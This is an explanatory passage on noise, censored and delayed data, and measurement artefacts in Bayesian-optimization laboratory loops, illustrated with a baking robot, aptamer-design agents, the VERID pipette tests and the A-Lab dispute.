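With the raw record as the benchmark, no option has an expected improvement (EI) of even half a point, so an operator who stops the loop when EI gets small might stop it now. Replacing the record with 60 fixes that but wrongly makes the repeat look best. The formula treats 60 as a fixed target, but 60 is an uncertain estimate for the same recipe the robot would be repeating, and a recipe can't improve on itself. Letham and colleagues found that EI with this kind of benchmark often proposes clusters of similar candidates and explores too little.

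Their method draws a plausible set of true scores for all the tested recipes, calculates ordinary EI against the best score in that set, and averages the results over many draws. It selects the rye loaf. They developed it at Facebook, where online experiments are often very noisy, and used it for dozens of optimizations. *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* (2023) also accounts for uncertainty in the current best, using the correlations between the model's estimates. Its model lets the noise differ between conditions.

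Noisy EI always gives a score of zero to an exact repeat of an earlier measurement, so an operator who uses it has to schedule replicates separately. The knowledge gradient, an alternative rule, scores each possible measurement by how much it should improve the final choice of recipe. A repeat can score highest under that rule, because finding out that the leading recipe's earlier result was due to luck may change which recipe the operator picks.

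The same problem arises when choosing a winner at the end of the campaign. Suppose another recipe has averaged 66 over nine loaves. The 340 g recipe still has the highest recorded score, 70, but after allowing for noise, the model estimates 64.4 for the other recipe and 60 for the 340 g recipe. Letham and colleagues describe choosing the recipe with the best estimated score as a typical strategy. This reduces the winner's curse, provided the noise term is about right.

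### When noise differs between recipes

Most laboratory campaigns assume that noise is the same under all conditions. Wakabayashi and Otsuka consider this a robust starting point when there are few replicates, but it can fail badly when some conditions are much harder to control. Suppose very wet doughs have noise of 15 points because they sometimes spread in the oven, while dry doughs have noise of 5 points. If the robot bakes one loaf from each of ten wet and ten dry recipes, all equally good, the top score will come from a wet dough about 96% of the time.

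Using a single noise setting for both kinds of dough makes this worse, because the robot gives too much weight to the noisy wet-dough readings and too little to the more reliable dry-dough readings. If the setting comes from the average variance of the two groups, it is 11.2 points, and a reading of 70 raises the estimate from 50 to 58.9 for either dough. The correct estimates are 56.2 for the wet dough and 66 for the dry one.

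The remedy is a model that estimates the noise separately for different conditions, but this needs replicates in each condition. A few loaves give only a rough estimate of the noise, so it is usually safer to estimate one noise level for all the wet doughs than one for each recipe.

### Checking the uncertainty during a run

A length scale that is too long can make the stated uncertainty too narrow, even when the noise term is right. Suppose the robot has baked enough loaves with 340 g of water to estimate their score to within a point. For a recipe with 370 g, the model gives an uncertainty of 9.9 points if the length scale is 15 g, but only 4.8 points if it is 60 g. A few early results may not be enough to tell these length scales apart, and software that settles on one value leaves the uncertainty about that choice out of its estimate.

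Sudden changes can also make a model's uncertainty estimates too low. If dough collapses above 345 g of water, the scores at 340 g are little help in predicting those at 350 g, but an ordinary kernel still links the two recipes closely. According to Wakabayashi and Otsuka, the same problem can happen where a material changes phase, and the model then smooths over the boundary and understates its uncertainty there.

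An operator can catch many of these problems by saving each prediction before the measurement and comparing it with the result:

*z* = (reading − prediction) / √(*σ*² + noise variance)

The formula includes the noise variance because *σ* covers only the uncertainty in the recipe's true score, and a single reading also contains noise. If the model is well calibrated, the *z* values average about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, and about 95% of them lie between −1.96 and 1.96.

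In the example above, the robot with noise set to 2 predicts 69.2 for the next loaf of the 340 g recipe, with a 95% interval of 63.7 to 74.7. Only about 27% of such loaves would score in that range, so a few repeats would be enough to cast doubt on the model. Smaller errors take longer to detect. In twenty predictions from a well-calibrated model, about one reading should fall outside its 95% interval. Four or more will do so only 1.6% of the time, so four misses are a good reason to stop and examine the model.

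The pattern of misses can help identify the cause. If the readings scatter too widely on both sides of the predictions, the noise setting may be too low or the length scale too long. If they keep falling on one side, the instrument or the ingredients may have changed, and widening the intervals would only hide the shift. If the most promising recipes disappoint, the cause may be selection, because an acquisition rule tends to pick recipes whose results the model overestimates. Testing a few randomly chosen recipes shows whether the model is wrong everywhere or mainly for the kinds of recipes the robot has been testing.

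Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, argue that calibration matters more than raw accuracy when laboratory conditions shift. Their survey doesn't test the claim, but the example above supports it. The robot would have good reason to check a recipe again if its estimate were 69 with an uncertainty of 10, but very little reason if the uncertainty were 2.

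### How precision affects the number of experiments

When the robot compares only two recipes, halving the noise cuts the number of loaves it needs by three quarters. Researchers use simulations to estimate the effect on a whole campaign, which is harder to calculate because results for one recipe also carry information about others.

In 2024, Volk and Abolhasani simulated a search over six settings on a standard test surface with many peaks and valleys. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 and ran ten searches at each level. More noise made the search slower and the model's predictions worse. They tested only one surface and one search method, which combined neural networks with the upper confidence bound.

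Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, tested how noise interacts with the shape of the surface. They simulated Bayesian optimization on five surfaces with two settings each. Every surface had a single peak of the same height, but some peaks were much narrower than others. Noise had little effect on the method's eventual advantage over random search, but it greatly increased the number of experiments needed to reach that advantage, most of all for the narrowest peaks.

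A likely reason is that on a smooth surface, many neighbouring recipes have similar scores, so the model can average out noise across them. Near a narrow peak, only a few very similar recipes help. Better precision therefore helps most when the operator expects small changes in a recipe to change its score a lot.

Adesiji and colleagues also reviewed 42 studies of real materials problems. The median study reached its target with a sixth of the experiments that the comparison method needed, although reported speed-ups ranged from 1.3 to 100 times. The best result was usually furthest ahead of random search's best after 10 to 20 experiments per setting, and the gap then began to narrow.

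One of the reviewed studies compared Bayesian optimization with 50 expert chemists, who each tried to improve the yield of a reaction using a table of existing measurements. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, Bayesian optimization was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the table, which none of the chemists did.

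These figures are weaker evidence about learning from noisy feedback than they seem. Of the 33 speed-ups that Adesiji and colleagues list, only 7 come from new physical experiments, while 19 come from replaying stored measurements. A stored table returns the same number every time an algorithm selects a recipe. If a mediocre recipe got a high reading by chance, that reading is treated as its true value, and the algorithm is scored as if it had found a good recipe. Even in physical tests, researchers usually compare the best results observed, which tend to be overestimates because of the winner's curse.

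### The PoLARIS nanocrystal laboratory

PoLARIS, an automated laboratory at North Carolina State University, shows how fast such a search can run on real material. Junbin Li, Milad Abolhasani and their colleagues described it in *Nature Communications* in May 2026. It makes nanoplatelets, sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick, from lead-free compounds called double perovskites. The team wanted to find the recipe whose crystals give off the brightest light.

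According to NC State's release, *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, people chose the starting chemicals and the goal. The system, PoLARIS, then varied the amounts of the ingredients, the temperature and the reaction time. It tested each recipe in a tiny droplet flowing through a tube, measured the light from the resulting crystals, and used the result to choose the next recipe. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, and the crystals it found were the brightest of their type, according to the release.

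By Adesiji and colleagues' rule of thumb, 120 experiments are about right for a search over 6 to 12 settings. Making ten more droplets of the winning recipe would take only about an hour and would show how much of its brightness was luck. The release gives no figures for the variation between repeated droplets or for what a random search would have found in the same time. The result is good evidence that a machine can search a complicated set of recipes quickly, but it doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

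The researchers also used PoLARIS to study how the starting chemicals react and how the crystals form. Abolhasani considers this more valuable than the recipe alone because it helped the team understand why the recipe worked. Researchers can also use such an explanation to check the search, because it predicts the results of experiments the optimizer had no reason to run.

### What convergence guarantees assume

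Mathematicians have proved that some forms of Bayesian optimization get closer to the best recipe as results accumulate, even noisy ones. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) gives what it describes as the first error bound, with a rate, for expected improvement with a Gaussian process and noisy results. The proof assumes that the true scores follow the model's prior. In the baking example, this means that the scores across all possible recipes look like a typical random draw from the Gaussian process, with the right kernel and length scale. The result is also asymptotic. It describes what happens as the number of experiments grows without limit, so a laboratory that can run only 100 may stop long before the guarantee is of much use.

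The basic model also assumes that measurement errors are independent and average zero. Batch effects make the errors correlated, and a tasting panel that favours glossy crusts shifts their average away from zero. The calibration check won't detect this bias, because the panel's later scores have the same bias as its earlier ones.

The theory also assumes that a recipe's true score stays the same. Volk and Abolhasani describe a droplet reactor in which one chemical degraded within two days, so they had to prepare a fresh supply every other day. Otherwise, the same settings would have produced different results later in the run. Chen and colleagues add that in soft materials such as gels and polymers, the order and timing of earlier steps can change the outcome. Two samples with identical recipes may then differ for reasons missing from the model's data, and the model will treat the difference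 as noise.

Operators can repair some of these mismatches, for example by adding the age of the chemicals to the model as another setting or by using a kernel that allows sudden changes, but each repair gives the model more to estimate from the same small number of results. When an addition brings in data from earlier campaigns, Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend checking it against a simpler model, because old results may reflect a different calibration or supplier and make the new search worse. The basic method also needs a number from every experiment, and a failed experiment may not produce one, as when a loaf sticks to the tin and falls apart.

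## Learning when results are missing, cut off or late

A surrogate model can learn only from the results it gets. In a real loop, runs fail, readings fall outside the instrument's range, rejected options go untested, and slow tests finish after the next decision is due. Each leaves a gap in the log. The right way to treat a gap depends on its cause, so the log should record the cause too.

### Failed runs

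If the robot discards a loaf that fell apart, its model still treats the recipe as untested, and the acquisition rule may keep proposing it. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a remedy called floor padding, which gives a failed experiment the worst valid score so far. The operator doesn't have to invent a penalty, and the model learns to avoid similar recipes. A search using floor padding needed only 35 runs to grow a stretched film of strontium ruthenate, a magnetic oxide, with the best electrical transport reported for such films. Early on, though, the penalty can be too mild. If the worst loaf so far scored 48, a loaf that fell apart also gets 48.

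Another approach is to estimate each recipe's chance of working and multiply its acquisition score by that chance. Suppose a wet dough has an expected improvement of 3 points but a 30% chance of holding together, while a drier one has an expected improvement of 1.6 points and a 90% chance. The weighted scores are 0.9 and 1.44, so the robot bakes the drier dough. In simulations, combining this approach with floor padding made the search more cautious, which is a drawback when the best recipes are close to the ones that fail.

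Both methods assume that the recipe caused the failure. If the robot's arm drops a good loaf before the panel can score it, and the software logs a zero, the model will underrate the recipe. With a prior guess of 50 ± 10 and noise of 10, a zero cuts the recipe's estimate to 25. It also cuts the estimate for an untested recipe with 10 g more water to 30. After the false zero, the robot would need seven loaves scoring 70, instead of one, to raise the first recipe's estimate to 60.

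Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend treating equipment and measurement faults separately, for instance by measuring again. If the cause is unclear, the robot can rerun the recipe. When random faults spoil 5% of runs, they will spoil both runs in only one of 400 pairs, so a second failure is strong evidence that the recipe is at fault. A mechanical fault can also depend on the recipe, as when sticky dough jams the arm. Dropping those runs would make sticky doughs look better than they are.

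### Readings beyond the instrument's limit

Suppose a chemistry robot compares two recipes. Recipe A yields 5 or 15 mg equally often, and recipe B always yields 12 mg. The instrument can't detect yields below 10 mg, so half of A's runs come back blank. B is the better recipe because A's true mean is 10 mg, but the robot's choice depends on how it treats the blanks.

| Treatment of A's blanks | Estimated mean for A | Recipe chosen |
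|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 15 mg | A |
| Record them as 10 mg | 12.5 mg | A |
| Record them as 0 mg | 7.5 mg | B |
| Use a censored likelihood | 10.6 mg | B |

Recording blanks as zeros picks the right recipe here, but only because B is well ahead. A third recipe that yields 11 mg four times in five and nothing otherwise has a mean of 8.8 mg, and this method would wrongly rank it above A.

A censored likelihood uses exactly what the instrument reported. The likelihood of a possible mean is how probable the observed data would be if that mean were correct. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) describes the standard version, the Tobit likelihood. A visible reading contributes the height of the bell curve at that reading, and a censored one contributes the area under the curve beyond the limit. For recipe A, the blank contributes the probability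 of a yield below 10 mg. The table shows the calculation for one blank and one reading of 15 mg, using A's true standard deviation of 5 mg.

| Possible mean for A | Probability of a blank | Height of the curve at 15 mg (peak = 1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg | 0.159 | 1.000 | 0.159 |
| 12.5 mg | 0.309 | 0.882 | 0.272 |
| 10.6 mg | 0.452 | 0.679 | 0.307 |
| 10 mg | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.303 |
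| 7.5 mg | 0.691 | 0.325 | 0.224 |

The product is highest at a mean of 10.6 mg. A mean of 15 mg fits the visible readings perfectly but would make blanks rare, so ten blanks and ten readings of 15 mg are about 700 times less likely under a mean of 15 mg than under 10.6 mg. If the software also has to estimate the spread, the peak moves to 10.8 mg, still safely below B.

The estimate isn't exactly 10 because A's yields take only two values and don't follow a bell curve. Assuming a bell curve can also cause larger errors, because the log shows only how often A falls below 10 mg and the estimate of how far below comes from the curve. If A's low runs yielded 9.5 mg instead of 5, its mean would be 12.25 mg and A would be the better recipe, yet the log would be the same. To check the assumption, the operator can concentrate a few of the blank samples and measure them again.

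Some instruments have two limits, one for detecting a substance and a higher one for measuring it accurately. For a result between the two, *The Bayesian Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model for Spatio-Temporal Stream Networks* (2026) uses the probability that the reading falls in that interval. Another option is to fill in the hidden values, which *Bayesian Optimization With Censored Response Data* (2013) draws from the part of the model's prediction that lies beyond the limit. Drawing several values keeps the uncertainty that a single fixed value would remove.

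In *Efficient Gaussian Process Modeling for Large Replicated and Censored Data*, Zhang, Kang and Li (2026) measured how much the treatment of cut-off results matters when an instrument has an upper limit. They simulated water flow through a borehole at 2,000 combinations of eight settings, with up to three noisy results each, and hid the exact values of the highest fifth of the results. They then used a Gaussian process to predict new results.

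| Treatment of readings above the limit | Average error below the limit | Average error above it | 95% intervals containing the result, above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.99 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Censored likelihood | 1.11 | 10.63 | 32% |
| Dropped | 1.51 | 17.72 | 13% |
| Set to the limit | 1.62 | 31.20 | 3% |

The errors are in cubic metres a year, and the limit was about 115. Of the test results above the limit, the censored likelihood correctly identified 97%, compared with 58% when the researchers dropped the hidden readings and 44% when they set them to the limit. So it finds the region of high values well, but its error there is still eleven times what it would be with full data, and its 95% intervals contain the result only 32% of the time. This is a serious problem for a loop that seeks the highest value, because the best settings lie in that region and the acquisition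 rule relies on the stated uncertainty. Diluting the samples to bring them back into range would help more than a better model.

Sometimes a loop censors its own results to save time. Suppose it is searching for settings that make a program run fast, and the best so far takes 10 minutes. It can stop a bad run after 20 minutes and log the time as "more than 20 minutes". According to *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020), stopping poor runs early can speed up a search by orders of magnitude, and the paper uses the Tobit approach to train neural networks on the resulting data. *Learned Offline Query Planning via Bayesian Optimization* (2025), which looks for faster ways to run database queries, also uses its model to choose the time limit, based on how the model would change if the run hit that limit.

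### Outcomes seen only for the action taken

Even when every run returns a clean number, the loop records only the outcome of the option it chose. Suppose the baking robot receives 100 sacks of strong flour and 100 of weak flour, and bakes one loaf from each sack with either long or short kneading. It predicts that strong flour needs long kneading, so it chooses long kneading 90% of the time for strong flour and 10% of the time for weak flour.

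| Flour | Kneading | Chance of being chosen | Loaves | Average score | Weight per loaf | Weighted loaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Long | 0.9 | 90 | 70 | 1.11 | 100 |
| Strong | Short | 0.1 | 10 | 75 | 10 | 100 |
| Weak | Long | 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Weak | Short | 0.9 | 90 | 55 | 1.11 | 100 |

Short kneading scores 5 points higher than long kneading with either flour. But when the loaves from both flours are averaged together, long kneading scores 68 and short kneading scores 57, because most of the long-kneaded loaves were made with the better flour.

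Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the chance that the robot would choose that option in that situation. The robot had a 10% chance of choosing short kneading for strong flour, so each loaf made that way counts ten times, for itself and for the nine similar sacks that got long kneading. The weighted averages are (70 + 50)/2 = 60 for long kneading and (75 + 55)/2 = 65 for short, which gives the correct difference of 5.

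The correction makes the estimate noisier. With noise of 10 points per loaf, the weighted average for short kneading has a standard error of 1.67 points, because half of its weight comes from only ten loaves. A hundred short-kneaded loaves split evenly between the flours would have given a standard error of 1.0 point. The uneven split therefore gives only as much precision as 36 evenly split loaves. If the robot had chosen short kneading for strong flour 1% of the time, each of those loaves would have had to represent a hundred.

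If the robot never chooses a short knead for strong flour, the weighting method fails completely, because the weight would be 1 divided by 0 and there is no loaf to apply it to. Short-kneaded strong flour could score 30 or 90, and the log would be the same. A surrogate model will still produce an estimate, but the estimate will come from the model's assumptions and from loaves made with weak flour.

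This affects many of the loops in the previous section. An acquisition rule that always takes the top-scoring candidate gives that candidate a probability of 1 and all the others 0, so its log can't be reweighted afterwards. The simplest fix is to choose at random in a small share of runs and record each candidate's selection probability at the time. Thompson sampling, an acquisition rule that Wakabayashi and Otsuka also discuss, is already partly random. It draws one plausible version of the score surface from the model and picks the best recipe on it, so any recipe that might be the best has some chance of being chosen.

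The recorded probabilities must also account for everything that influenced the choice. If a baker overrides the robot whenever the dough feels slack, the logged probabilities are wrong and the comparison is confounded, meaning that a hidden cause affects both the choice and the result.

### Results that arrive late

A baking robot can start its next batch long before a tasting panel has scored the last one. If it waits for every score, the ovens sit idle. If it continues without them, it will probably pick the same recipe again, because its data and model haven't changed.

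In the earlier example with the upper confidence bound, the rye loaf came first with 76.0, ahead of the loaf with 350 g of water at 74.5. The robot would keep baking rye until the panel scored the rye loaf. A simple remedy is to assume that the pending loaf has already scored exactly what the model predicts. The rye estimate then stays at 56, but its uncertainty falls from 10 to 7.1, which lowers its bound to 70.1, so the robot bakes the 350 g loaf next. When the real score arrives, it replaces the assumed one.

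Assigning a single made-up score to an unfinished experiment ignores how uncertain that score is. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe more careful methods that average over many possible outcomes or lower the acquisition score around experiments in progress. A project searching for organic laser materials across several laboratories filled in missing results with outcomes drawn from its Gaussian process. Such demonstrations are still less common than loops that wait for a full batch to finish.

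These methods keep the equipment busy and avoid duplicates, but they add no information. If a test takes three months, a one-year project can use its results to change course at most three times, however many samples it runs at once. Zitnik and her co-authors say that AI systems in biomedicine will have to reason over horizons of days to months and learn from sparse, late feedback.

Delay also creates bias when bad results arrive sooner than good ones. Suppose the robot tests how long bread lasts before it goes mouldy. Half the loaves of recipe C last 3 days and half last 9, for a mean of 6, while every loaf of recipe D lasts 4 days. On day 5, the finished tests average 3 days for C and 4 for D, so the loop ranks D higher. The unfinished loaves are censored results, and the log should list them as "more than 5 days". Even if they all went mouldy on day 5, C would average 4 days, the same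 as D.

### Using a proxy while waiting

If the final test is slow or expensive, a loop can take a quicker or cheaper measurement first. The robot might check how far the dough has risen after an hour before deciding whether to bake it and call in the panel. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) presents a method for processes like this, where each stage produces something the next stage uses.

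Their method fits a separate Gaussian process to each stage. In the bakery, the first would predict the rise from the dough recipe, and the second would predict the panel's score from the rise and the oven settings. The software keeps an inventory of half-finished samples. At every step, it calculates how much the final score is expected to improve from finishing each one, and from starting a new one. For a new sample, it averages over the possible intermediate results. It then chooses the most promising option, so a poor dough may never be baked.

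Torresi and Friederich compared this with ordinary Bayesian optimization, which always runs the whole process and looks only at the final result. On artificial two-stage problems, their method did better in all nine combinations of simple and complicated stages. They also ran it on stored data about molecules, with four goals:

| Goal | Proxy | Cost of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Two electron energy levels (two separate searches) | A fast quantum calculation | A tenth of the accurate calculation |
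| Low solubility in water | A property computed from the molecule's structure | Treated as free |
| Low hydration energy | A molecular simulation | A fiftieth of the physical experiment |

In every search except the one for hydration energy, Torresi and Friederich's method found a molecule in the best 1% with half the budget that ordinary optimization needed. In the hydration search, their method, which could stop early, still did better than ordinary optimization. A rival method that used the same simulations but finished every sample did worse than ordinary optimization, which suggests that having a proxy isn't enough.

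They found that treating all steps as equally expensive generally worked better than dividing each step's expected improvement by its cost. They also found that when the final stage is easy to model, most of the uncertainty is in the earlier stages, so the algorithm may run too few final tests and miss the best result. Their software lets the user set a minimum share of tests for each stage.

All of this evidence comes from artificial functions and existing datasets, and none of the tests used a deliberately misleading proxy. In the artificial problems, the final result depended on the intermediate one, but a real proxy may be only loosely related to the outcome. Suppose the robot makes 100 doughs, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and picks the one that rises most. If the correlation between rise and score is 0.9, the chosen dough will score about 11.3 points above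 average. The gain falls to 6.3 points if the correlation is 0.5, and to 2.5 points if it is 0.2. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that repeatedly measuring a weak or strongly biased proxy can use up the budget without improving the search much.

A proxy can also work for typical samples and fail for those with the highest proxy scores. More rise usually means better bread, but the dough that rises furthest may collapse in the oven. A loop that bakes only the highest doughs will detect this failure, because it gets final scores for them. It won't detect a flat dough that would have made excellent bread, because it never bakes one. Baking a few doughs at random, whatever their rise, would address this instance of the zero-probability problem.

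### How much the feedback can reveal

Partial monitoring is a branch of mathematics that studies what a learner can achieve when it sees only part of what happens. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment produces an outcome, which together determine a loss and a signal. The learner sees the signal but not necessarily the loss. It knows in advance which loss and signal go with each combination of action and outcome.

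The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss from using the best single action in every round. The theory classifies games by how regret grows with the number of rounds, *T*, when the learner uses the best possible strategy and the outcomes are as unfavourable as they can be. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) proved that almost all games with two outcomes fall into four classes. Bartók and colleagues extended this to nearly all finite games, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification. The numbers below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

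| Class | Regret grows as | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √*T* | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hard | *T*^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | *T* | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In a trivial game, one action is always at least as good as every other, so there is nothing to learn. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero in easy games and, more slowly, in hard ones, but not in hopeless ones.

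*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the difference between easy and hard games by how much loss a learner must accept to get information. Antos and colleagues illustrate an easy game with an orchard that can either sell an apple or taste it. The orchard loses one unit if it sells a rotten apple or tastes a healthy one, which it can then no longer sell. Only tasting reveals whether an apple is rotten. Tasting is also the right action when most apples are rotten, so getting information adds loss only to the extent that tasting is the worse choice. If the losses of two actions differ by Δ per round, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² tries. Each try adds a loss of Δ, for a total of about 1/Δ. When Δ is smaller than 1/√*T*, even choosing wrongly in all *T* rounds adds less than √*T*. The added loss in the worst case is therefore about √*T*.

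Their example of a hard game is a spam filter that can ask the user for the correct label. Asking adds as much to the filter's loss as a mistake does, so it is never the best action in itself. If the filter asks *m* times, the questions add *m* to its loss, and its remaining uncertainty of about 1/√*m* adds at most *T*/√*m* over the other rounds. The total is smallest when *m* is proportional to *T*^(2/3), which explains the exponent. The filter should therefore ask only a hundred times as many questions when the run is a thousand times longer.

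If nothing is known about A's hidden yields, the chemistry robot with the 10 mg limit can't reliably learn whether A or B is better, however many runs it does. Suppose the hidden yields could be either 5 or 9.5 mg. In the first case B is better by 2 mg a run, and in the second A is better by 0.25 mg. The robot gets the same mixture of blanks and 15s in both cases, so it will choose A equally often in both. Choosing A in one run out of nine minimizes the worst-case average loss, but the robot still loses about 0.222 mg a run in either case, which adds up to 222 mg after a thousand runs and 222,000 mg after a million.

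Some strategies for hopeless games are better than others. Always choosing B risks 0.25 mg a run, while always choosing A risks 2 mg. The usual classification puts both strategies in the same class, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* lists finding a finer measure as an open problem. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) mentions an alternative definition of regret that compares the learner with a goal it could achieve.

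The theorem covers a finite list of actions. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends it to games whose losses and signals are linear functions of unknown quantities. The paper describes a full classification for continuous actions, such as using any amount of water between 300 and 400 g, as an open question. However many actions there are, more rounds can't distinguish between two possible states of the world that produce the same signals but call for different choices.

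A censored likelihood avoids this problem by assuming a bell curve, which effectively rules out the 9.5 mg case. If that assumption is wrong, more runs will only make the robot more confident in the wrong recipe. It is safer to add an action that produces a different signal, such as sending some of A's blank samples to a more sensitive instrument. If the hidden yield is always the same, one such measurement is enough. If it varies from run to run, the game changes from hopeless to hard, and the robot has to keep paying for measurements, as the spam filter pays for labels.

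## Telling a real effect from an artefact in an automated laboratory

An artefact is a result that reflects the measuring procedure instead of the thing under study. Feedback loops are especially vulnerable to artefacts because the rule for choosing the next experiments favours high readings, whatever causes them. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 molecules for ones that bind to a certain protein. Ten do, and another 50 stick to the plastic dish, which gives the same reading. If the next round tests the same number of variants of each hit, five out of six will descend from a molecule that sticks to plastic. The average reading will rise sharply, mostly because more of the molecules stick to the dish.

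### What each control can rule out

Google researchers faced this problem when they used language-model agents to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold into shapes that can bind a protein. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory attaches the protein to magnetic beads, mixes them with about 1,000 different strands, pulls the beads out with a magnet and washes them. A sequencing machine then counts the remaining strands. A strand's share of the mixture can grow because it binds the protein, but also because it sticks to the bead or is copied unusually well during preparation for sequencing.

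| Check | In the aptamer test | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Beads with no protein | Strands that stick to the beads |
| Off-target control | Beads with a different protein | Strands that stick to proteins in general |
| Negative control | Random DNA sequences | A procedure that finds binders where there are none |
| Positive control | Strands already known to bind | A test that misses real binders |
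| Second method | Each strand made and tested separately | Errors from copying, sequencing or mixing the strands |

A failed positive control is hard to interpret. Cutts and colleagues tested four published aptamers for the muscle protein myoglobin, and none of them bound. Either the published claims don't hold under these conditions or the test missed real binding.

Strands in a shared tube all get the same treatment, but many laboratories put each sample in its own well on a plate, where position can matter. A standard plate has 96 wells, 36 of them on the edge. Suppose evaporation makes edge wells read 10 points high, and a robot compares two equally good recipes with 48 wells each. If one recipe fills all the edge wells, it will seem 7.5 points better on every plate with that layout. If the robot assigns the wells at random, the edge effect typically adds an error of about 1 point in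 either direction. Averaging over several plates with different random layouts reduces that error further.

### The myoglobin binders

In the raw readings from the search for myoglobin aptamers, the share of strands enriched at least twofold rose from 6.5% in the first round to 12.4% in the second. After correction for strands sticking to bare beads, however, the share of newly designed strands that counted as binders fell from 10.2% to 3.7%.

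In the off-target comparison, 89 strands bound myoglobin, but the agents had designed 72 of them for other proteins. Strands designed for other proteins bound myoglobin more often (13.9%) than strands designed for it (9.3%). The researchers' specificity score fell from 75.0% to 19.1%.

An agent analysing the counts found that 97% of the cross-reactive strands were G-quadruplexes, compact four-stranded folds whose negative charge helps them stick to many surfaces. For the third round, the agents changed the design rules to limit these folds and gave 72% of the myoglobin designs other shapes. The hit rate rose to 33.5% and specificity recovered to 72.4%.

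A comparison within the third round supports the diagnosis better than the rise between rounds does, because many things changed between rounds. About 45% of the designs with other shapes bound myoglobin, compared with under 3% of the remaining G-quadruplexes. People also kept the test solution the same throughout, although the agents had suggested changing it, so a new solution can't explain the improvement. The agents couldn't ban G-quadruplexes from the whole project, because thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme and the project's other target, naturally binds them.

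Corrections can introduce artefacts. The bead correction fits a line that predicts each strand's enrichment on protein-coated beads from its enrichment on bare ones, and attributes any enrichment above the line to the protein. This worked for myoglobin, where the line explained 63.5% of the variation. For thrombin, the line sloped downwards, so the method attributed more of a strand's enrichment to thrombin the more the strand stuck to bare beads. An agent spotted the negative slope and proposed comparing the two enrichments directly.

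An agent also suspected that Boltz-2, a program that predicts how molecules fit together, was favouring the sticky folds. The third round included 25 strands with high Boltz-2 scores to test this. None bound, though about eight would have at the round's overall hit rate.

As a second method, Cutts and colleagues made eight thrombin candidates separately, attached a fluorescent dye to each and measured how strongly they bound. Brightness correlated well with the earlier enrichment (0.90), so copying errors are unlikely to explain the enrichment. But this test also used thrombin on magnetic beads, so it was not fully independent, and it provides no direct evidence about the myoglobin strands. The hits also varied in strength, with the four strands adapted from published aptamers binding at nanomolar concentrations and the four wholly new ones binding only weakly or not detectably.

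People still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*.

### VERID and the faulty pipette

Artefacts can also come from the way a robot handles liquids. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) present VERID, a Google system that keeps a live software model of the lab bench, including the contents of each well and the state of each pipette tip. They tested it with food dye and water, so biological variation couldn't obscure mechanical faults.

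In one test, the robot's row of eight pipette tips was 0.8 mm too long for the trough of dye, so the agent stirred the dye with seven tips and left the eighth dry. Later, the samples from the eighth tip absorbed 28–47% less light than the others, as if that tip were delivering too little dye. The agent stopped the protocol and designed comparisons.

| Tips used to stir | Absorbance, stirring tips | Absorbance, dry tips |
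|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.58 |
| 1 to 7 | about 2.25 | 1.63 |
| 2 to 8 | about 2.2 | 1.58 |

Of the eight pipette tips, only tip 8 gave a low reading, and it was the only one not used for stirring. When the agent left tip 1 out of the stirring instead, the low reading moved to tip 1. The low reading was the accurate one, because stirring had coated the inside of the other seven tips with dye, which later washed into the wells and added 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre dose. A majority vote among the tips would have wrongly identified tip 8 as faulty.

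In another test, the agent noticed a problem but didn't find its cause. The robot was meant to halve each dye's concentration at every step, but it diluted three of the four dyes only 1.4- to 1.5-fold. After ten steps at 1.45-fold, the liquid would be about 25 times as concentrated as intended. The agent attributed this to poor mixing. A human operator watched the video and saw that the pipette tips were too close to the bottom of the wells, where they picked up dense dye and sometimes pressed against the floor and became blocked. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing across the full depth brought the dilution to 1.92–1.99-fold.

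### The A-Lab dispute

Even a correct measurement can lead to a false discovery if the software misinterprets it. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

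The targets were inorganic compounds that computer calculations predicted to be stable. Robots mixed powdered ingredients, heated them in furnaces and took an X-ray diffraction pattern of each product. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, so the pattern of peaks helps identify a compound. Since the targets were supposed to be new, no measured patterns existed for them, and the team simulated the patterns from the predicted crystal structures.

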